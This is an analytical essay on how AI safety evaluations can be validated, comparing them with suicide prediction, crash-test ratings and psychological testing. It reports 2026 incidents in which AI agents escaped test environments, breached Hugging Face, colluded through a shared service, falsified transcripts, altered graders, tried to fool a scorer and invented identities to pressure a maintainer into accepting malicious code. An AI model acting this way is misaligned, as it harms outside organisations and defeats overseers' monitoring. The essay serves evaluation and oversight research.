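Psychiatrists have used cohorts for decades to test whether they can predict suicide. In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, Pokorny (1983) assessed 4,800 people admitted to an American veterans' hospital and followed them for about five years. Sixty-seven died by suicide. Pokorny had used known risk factors to classify 803 patients as high-risk, and 30 of the 67 were among them, giving a sensitivity of 45% and a positive predictive value of 3.7%.

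The high-risk patients died by suicide four times as often as the rest, so the prediction had some value. But 773 of the 803 high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and more than half of the deaths were among patients not classified as high-risk. Because suicide is rare even among psychiatric inpatients, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have raised the positive predictive value only to about 11%.

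Far more data and better statistics have not changed this much. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with over 14 million participants. Most models ranked people well by risk, but for deaths by suicide most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal et al., 2025) reviewed newer methods. About 6% of the people the algorithms classed as high-risk later died by suicide, and more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classed as low-risk.

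Phoning 100 people may be worthwhile if a few of them are in danger, but detaining all 100 in hospital is very hard to justify on the same evidence. Clinicians also treat patients they are worried about, so some of the apparent false positives may be people whom treatment saved, though the studies cannot show how many.

### Crash-test ratings

Engineers have had more success validating crash tests for cars. In the American government's frontal test, they drive a car into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour and score it on the forces measured on belted dummies. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, Kahane (1994) tested whether these scores were related to deaths on the road by comparing the two cars' scores in nearly 400 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and at least one died. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of the car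 with the good score was about 20 to 25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with the poor score.

People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully, which would make the ratings look more predictive than they are. Comparing two drivers who hit each other reduces this problem, because the crash, road and time are the same for both.

In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) compared the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's side-impact ratings with driver deaths in real crashes. In crashes that struck the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The reductions for the two grades in between were 64% and 49%, so the risk fell at each step up the scale. These figures are adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

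Several things made the check possible. Thousands of people die in cars each year, and the federal government records every fatal crash, whatever the car's rating. Manufacturers sell hundreds of thousands of cars of one design and change it little for years, so one laboratory test applies to many crashes. Cars with poor ratings also stayed on the road. Suicide research had good death records too, but flagging people as at risk led to treatment, and each person has a different history.

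The same records also showed a gap in the tests. The Institute found that in newer cars, belted passengers in the back were 46% more likely to die than those in front. Carmakers had improved the front seats, where the dummy sat. In 2022 the Institute began rating cars on a frontal test with a second dummy behind the driver.

### When the warning prevents the harm

The treatment paradox would have arisen if a regulator had banned every car with a poor rating before it went on sale. Nobody would have died in those cars, so no study could have shown that the ratings were right.

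Suppose a test flags 100 AI systems, 90 of which would have caused harm, and developers withhold all 100. No harm follows, so every flag looks like a false positive. Withholding the systems also makes the test's sensitivity look too low. If the test cleared 10 other systems that later caused harm, it caught 90 of the 100 dangerous systems. But an investigator who counted only the harms that occurred would find just those 10 systems and conclude that the test had caught none.

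OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is one such case. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That seems the right decision given that result, but it means nobody will observe what the model would have done in public use. OpenAI published a system card for a later model, GPT-6.2, in November, but that model's record cannot show whether the verdict on GPT-6.1 was correct.

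Checking mainly flagged cases, as in the dementia example, also distorts the record. PSA tests have this problem because doctors usually biopsy a man's prostate only if his PSA is high. In *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter*, Thompson and colleagues (2004) reported finding cancer in 449 (15%) of 2,950 men who were biopsied after seven years of normal results. Many of those cancers would never have caused trouble.

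**Random follow-up** removes both biases. In the example above, if developers released 10 of the 100 flagged systems at random, they would expect 9 to do harm, which would soon confirm that the flags were accurate. This is tolerable when the harm is a wrong refund, but researchers may not run such an experiment when the harm is an attack on a hospital. Reviewers can still investigate a random sample of the cases that the test cleared, since those are in use anyway.

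**Staged release** limits the damage while people learn from the harms that occur. If a model does harm in 1 session in 1,000, a first stage of 5,000 sessions has a 99% chance of including at least one case and would include five on average. A release straight to 10 million sessions would include about 10,000. Staged release works only if the developer notices the harm before the next stage begins and the early users resemble the later ones.

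*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model got round restrictions that earlier models had worked within. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way to publish results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions.

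OpenAI then replayed a few of the old cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor. The test favors the safeguards because the same cases inspired them. The model also did not always attempt the same actions in the replay.

**Differences in timing between places** can stand in for a trial when a test or product reaches some places before others. Norway introduced breast screening county by county from 1996. Kalager and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Mortality in Norway*, found that deaths from breast cancer fell by 7.2 per 100,000 woman-years in counties with screening, compared with the years before. But they also fell by 4.8 in counties that were still waiting, mainly because treatment and awareness had improved. The effect of screening was therefore

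7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4 deaths per 100,000,

a third of the apparent benefit, and small enough that chance could explain it. The method assumes that both groups of counties would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Developers often launch products in some countries months before others, so researchers could use it for common harms such as fraud.

### Three sets of incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents did real damage, or tried to, while evaluators were testing them. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.

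The largest incident began when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Its agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

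On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst of these, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

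In each case the test itself created the danger. Medical investigators weigh a test's complications against its benefits, and they include injuries from laparoscopy in a trial's results. AI evaluators had mostly treated their tests as harmless. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation and did not benefit from it.

### What the earlier evaluations had shown

These incidents reflect fairly well on evaluations of capability. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with safeguards off to learn how well its models could find and exploit flaws, and the intrusion showed that they could do so against a real company. But the developers misjudged what the models would do unasked. Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in July, when the misconfigured tests had already been running for months, and later raised the rating.

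Running ExploitGym again would not have warned anyone who read only the scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that most agent tests record a pass or a fail, so an agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same mark as one that fails after deleting a project's files. Their review of published logs includes agents that looked up the answers to hacking challenges on blogs and agents that altered the code that graded them. Researchers had reported such cases in 2025, so this kind of behaviour was known, though not its scale.

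OpenAI's training logs contained a clearer warning. When OpenAI reviewed them after the intrusion, it found that cheating, probing of infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication between agents had all increased during the training of the main model involved. Staff had also noticed several signs as they happened.

| Date (2026) | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **8–13 May** | Agents in training try to get round network limits and leave notes for one another | None described |
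| **26 May** | Agents reach the internet; a team at OpenAI observes unauthorised access around this time | None described |
| **27 June** | An alert leads staff to agents using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| **5 July** | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service | Staff rebuild it and fix known flaws; cyber evaluations resume on 7 July |
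| **19 July** | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity, six days after the breach ended | Staff link it to Hugging Face and begin containment the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but it prevented nothing because the people who received it kept the evaluation running. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

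OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its detection methods, and it does not report a false alarm rate. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI would be a fairer test because OpenAI did not use them to design the monitoring.

OpenAI also built a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers use. The same evaluation could therefore have given a strong warning or almost none, depending on the set-up. A hundredfold is also less comforting when use is heavy. If, to invent a figure, 1 agent in 50 misbehaved in the research set-up and 1 in 5,000 in the product, a million comparable sessions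 would still include 200 cases. (Few customers set an impossible hacking task, so few sessions are comparable.)

Outsiders would want to run that evaluation and others on the main model, but nobody can now. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also prevents investigators from testing the model later, as they could test a frozen blood sample. A developer could instead keep such a model secured and let investigators test it in an isolated facility.

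### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

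(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This is case-control reasoning, since it starts from the agents' misbehaviour and works back to what set apart the tasks where it occurred. It suggests that evaluators should deliberately include impossible tasks and watch what agents do.

The event seems unlikely to have been an outlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour appeared more than two months before the breach. AISI then saw similar behaviour within two weeks of the breach, using a different challenge. One of its agents left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. In some of AISI's runs too, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that there was no permitted solution. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed,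 so impossible tasks don't fully explain it.

The investigators also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. This difference matters for designing future evaluations, because a test of whether agents will steal answers might miss agents that would rather deceive the scorer.

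The researchers acknowledged several limits to their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. These were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers received transcripts only from agents that had touched the message board, so they could not compare those agents with the tens of thousands that ExploitGym had launched.

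The agreed scope of the outside review excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the safeguards worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the review period, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June.

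One of the investigators later wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The surprise is some evidence about the evaluations, because they had not led someone who studies these models for a living to expect such an attack.

AISI concluded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. OpenAI points out in its account of the same runs that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. This makes it harder to say which actions count as disobedience, though inventing people to deceive a volunteer is a bad sign whatever the instructions.

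### From incidents to rates

AISI's report is unusually useful because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number affected. After one run triggered an alarm, staff read all 122 and found unsanctioned actions in 10. These were 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%, interval 0.1% to 15%) and none of the 44 with other models. The true uncertainty is larger because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

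Later tests show why rates from real use would be valuable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which fits its lower rate of serious flags in the simulated Codex tasks. Yet Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside evaluations in the same system card in which Astra invented identities and attacked simulated software projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports AISI's finding that, with its cyber filters off, Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

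Both results may be right. Completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness, and Astra is much more capable. It could misbehave less often in ordinary work and still do more damage when it does. Counting each model's incidents per million sessions, by severity, would show which evaluation better predicted real incidents.

### What incident reports lack

Crash researchers could validate their ratings because they had a nearly complete record of deaths, the number of cars on the road, and a score for each car model from the same test. Public reports of AI incidents usually provide none of these.

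Incident reports omit the number of uses. Three breaches in a hundred tests would be a very different finding from three in a million, yet Anthropic's disclosure became known by its number of victims. Early reports can also be incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic's count had risen from three incidents to four by September. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also report more incidents than one that does not, so it may look more dangerous.

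Few pre-release results can be compared across models because developers keep changing their tests. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, and it updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations within weeks of release. It rightly reran the new versions on Astra, but a case-control study would require running them on older models as well.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that investigations establish, among other things, the conditions and safeguards at the time, whether agents deceived people or colluded, which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. Such investigations would explain single incidents much better, but they would not show how often such incidents occur.

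Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers 2 days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also asks for any data they have on related near misses, which could help most with rare harms. These reports go to the regulator, not to researchers. It's also unclear how far the duty applies to models that the developer never intended to release, such as the main OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack.

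California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack arguably meets this second definition. AISI's runs probably do not qualify, because the law applies to developers and AISI is a government evaluator.

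The California law also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it receives. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to state how many sessions an incident came from, or to attach the results of the evaluations the model passed. Developers usually have both, so regulators could ask for them on the same form.

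## Justifying a test by argument when no outcome can be observed

Incident reports cannot be used to validate an evaluation of a harm that has never happened. Psychologists had a similar problem when they began testing for traits such as anxiety or creativity. They could check a test for trainee pilots against who later qualified, but no single event shows how anxious someone is. They learned to defend such a test with an argument that it measures the trait, and to check as many parts of that argument as they could.

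### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists assume people have and that shows in their test performance. To validate a test of a construct, psychologists work out what their theory of it predicts and check whether the predictions come true.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweating, but not for one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking (0.55). The scores are unrelated to the students' career aims, which counts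 against the alternative explanation that the test measures academic ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predicted relations a nomological network. Some of these relations must involve something observable, or no finding could count against the claim. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour support the claim more than the same number about similar kinds, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

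A test can become more trustworthy than the standard that first justified it. People initially accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. They now trust it over touch when the two disagree, because it gives more regular results and physicists have developed a theory that explains why mercury expands with heat.

Another check is whether coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork. If it does, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. AI developers could apply the same reasoning to a model whose safety score rises after training while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

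### From a valid test to a justified use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) treats validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* adds that anyone judging validity must also consider the social consequences of using the score. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, asked testers to set out every inference and assumption between a person's answers and the decision based on them. On his account, a use of a score is valid if the tester has stated it clearly and supported it with suitable evidence, but not if it is vague or depends on doubtful assumptions.

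The same score can therefore justify one use and not another. Answering 35% of a set of laboratory questions correctly may be enough to show that a model is worse at them than its predecessor. To conclude that the model is safe to release, its developer must also have evidence about attackers and what they need.

### A worked argument

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer sets a limit of 50% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and the model scores 35%. The developer concludes that releasing the model would not noticeably raise the risk of an attack.

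This conclusion depends on the four claims in the table, which are adapted from the assumptions that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Best performance:** attackers could not get a much better score from the model | Several skilled teams, using a version without safety training, stop finding improvements | An outside team gets a far higher score, or the model proves to have underperformed on purpose |
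| **Needed tasks:** a real attacker has to do what the test measures | Specialists trace each known route to the weapon and find that all of them require these skills | Someone completes a harmless version of the process without them |
| **Little help:** a model that fails the test makes an attack no more likely to succeed | Uplift trials find that models with similar scores do not help novices | Novices do much better with a model that scored below the limit |
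| **No missed route:** the test covers every way the model could help | Independent teams search for other routes and find none | Anyone finds a route that the test does not cover |

Evaluators can support the claim about best performance if they have advantages that attackers lack. For example, they may be able to train the model further, while the public can use it only under monitoring. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. The argument therefore also depends on the developer's security, which the test does not measure.

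The claim is much harder to support when a model might cause harm on its own initiative. Evaluators then have to find the limit of what the model can do, including things no human would think to ask for. Further training can bring out a hidden skill only if people have examples to train on, and they have none for a type of software flaw that nobody has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify the claim in this case.

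It is easy to confuse the claim that attackers need to do the tested tasks with the claim that a low-scoring model would give them little help. Even if every attacker has to troubleshoot experiments, one who is already good at it may want the model's help with something else. If its attempts were independent, a model that scores 35% would also give at least one right answer in three tries 73% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker who can tell which answer works. The developer therefore needs a reason for setting the limit at 50% instead of 20%.

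For missed routes, evaluators can borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams separately list the ways a model could help an attacker. One finds 20 and the other 15, with 12 on both lists, so together they have found 23. If the teams worked independently and every route was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25,

which suggests that about two are missing. The real number is probably higher, since a route that one team finds hard to think of will usually be hard for the other too. An AI system might also find routes that neither team would.

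### How doubt accumulates

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that the argument holds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%.

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 98.7% sure of each claim.

The claims may not be independent. If one mistake would make all four false, the argument could have as much as a 90% chance of holding. If no two could be false at once, the chance would be 60%. The weakest claim matters most. With three claims at 99% and one at 60%, the argument has a 58% chance of holding, and making the three strong claims certain would raise this only to 60%.

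A 34% chance that the argument fails is not a 34% chance of an attack, because a model can be harmless even though the argument for its safety is wrong. The overall risk is

P(attack) = P(argument holds) × P(attack if it holds) + P(argument fails) × P(attack if it fails).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong, and the yearly chance that the model leads to an attack is 1 in 100,000 if the argument holds and 1 in 100 if it fails. The overall yearly chance is then about 1 in 300. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a developer that reports only 1 in 100,000 leaves out most of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the same point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) about calculations meant to show that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth.

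Developers also use evaluations to judge whether they can safely train the next model, which requires more assumptions. They look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor and that the gap between them leaves enough time to test the model. If the seven assumptions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 48%. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators might earn some confidence through a good record of forecasts, but that no such record existed. OpenAI has since begun to build one for predicting rates of misbehaviour, but not new capabilities.

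### What an uncalibrated score can support

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety scores "fail to track real-world harm" unless they are calibrated against outcomes in the field. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, they argue, nobody knows whether its users suffer half as much harm. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and describe their counts as indicative. They found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew about, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished more severe harms from milder ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

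That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. A review of how researchers design benchmarks can show that nobody knows whether the scores track harm, but some scores may still track it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that give more direct evidence. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. In the other, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

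Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps between tests and use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Benchmark scores also leave out how different people use a system and what happens as a result. Finally, testers cannot anticipate every failure. Some models that refused a harmful request, for example, complied when researchers rephrased it in the past tense. Test results also often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, so a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge may overstate the danger.

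As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. The failure rate was about twice as high for hate and toxicity, and those requests were also nearly three times as common in a public collection of chats. The estimated rate of bad replies in real use was therefore about six times as high. This estimate is a better guide to what users will see, but it still measures bad replies rather than injuries.

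Yu and colleagues also extend one such calculation to an outcome, the number of lawsuits. They assume that a model fails 0.6% of copyright tests, that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round its safeguards, and that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit. A platform with 3.6 million queries a year would face about 0.4 lawsuits a year, costing roughly $14,000 on average. Every figure is rough, and they offer the result only as an illustration. But a much larger platform could compare such an estimate with the lawsuits it receives.

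Others reply that a score can support a limited claim without any data on harm. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tests whether models can distinguish a real instruction from one that appears in quoted text or a retrieved document. He says his 18 test items are for diagnosing faults in test questions, graders and particular model set-ups, and cannot certify a model for release or rank companies. A pilot with 54 model outputs was enough to find a fault in the grader, and finding it did not require knowing whether anyone came to harm. The grader, a language model, agreed with Reynolds's own labels 67% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of label, but it never gave the same label as he did to the outputs he had marked as risky.

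Reynolds is right that such modest claims need less evidence. A claim of danger also needs a shorter argument than a claim of safety, because one successful cyberattack in a test shows that the model can carry one out. But a developer that releases a model relies on the larger claim that the model is safe enough, even if the developer claims less in its report. Yu and colleagues' criticism applies in full to the release decision unless the developer can defend the rest of the argument.

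In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose a law requiring developers to publish their assumptions, with a justification for each, for outside experts to review. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Because Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, the rule could halt much of the work on advanced models. People who think the models are very dangerous may see that as the purpose of the rule, while others may see it as a flaw.

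### Whether an argument can support any conclusion

A determined developer could write a plausible argument for almost any model, and psychology's record suggests this danger is real. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "Rationalization is not construct validation", and complained that some testers offered elaborate reasoning in place of evidence. More than half a century later, Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, found that few researchers had followed their advice to test quantitatively the network of theoretical relationships behind a measure. As a result, he writes, nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

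In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years.

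**Fixing the claims in advance** makes it harder to fit the argument to the result. Suppose a developer could analyse its results in five reasonable ways, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the errors were independent, a developer that chose its analysis after seeing the results could clear a dangerous model 67% of the time. Cronbach and Meehl also required fresh data whenever a researcher changed the test or the theory after a failed prediction. Under that rule, an AI developer that raised a danger threshold after a model crossed it could not use the old results to justify the new threshold.

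**Outside reviewers** can notice assumptions that the developer has stopped questioning, but they need enough time and access, and they have to use them. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, approved the safety case without reading BAE's reports. Reviewers of AI systems also depend on the developer for much of their evidence, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose their training data or internal test results.

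**Stated defeaters** are findings that the developer agrees beforehand to treat as grounds for withdrawing a claim, like those in the last column of the worked argument. They are useful only if someone looks for them. A developer that says a higher score from an outside team would defeat its claim should give such teams access to the model, and perhaps offer a prize. Cronbach and Meehl applied a similar standard to defenders of the Rorschach inkblot test, who cited its successful predictions as a reason to accept the whole system of interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl replied that the failed predictions meant the system had to be rebuilt.

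### Scoring the experts

The probabilities in such an argument usually come from experts, whose confidence may be misplaced. Investigators can check this by asking the same experts about events whose outcomes they will soon learn. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke described a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Forecasters often use the Brier score,

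(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. An expert who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Suppose an expert gives each of many events a 90% chance, and only 75% of them happen. The expert's average score is 0.21, compared with 0.19 for someone who gave each event a 75% chance. The difference in score is small, but the expert's error compounds when an argument depends on several claims. If all four claims in the worked argument have a 75% chance of being true instead of 90%, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from 66% to 32%.

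The forecasting questions can come from parts of the argument. Experts could estimate the chance that another team will raise the model's score above 50% within six months, or that a new group of specialists will find a route missing from the list. They could also predict the result of the next uplift trial before it begins.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The typical expert expected AI not to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests run with the institute's partners indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025. This is a good reason to give less weight to those experts' views on how fast AI is improving, but it is only weak evidence about their judgment of how attackers behave.

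The same experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. A regulator would probably care more about those figures than about the date, but they are far harder to score. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.
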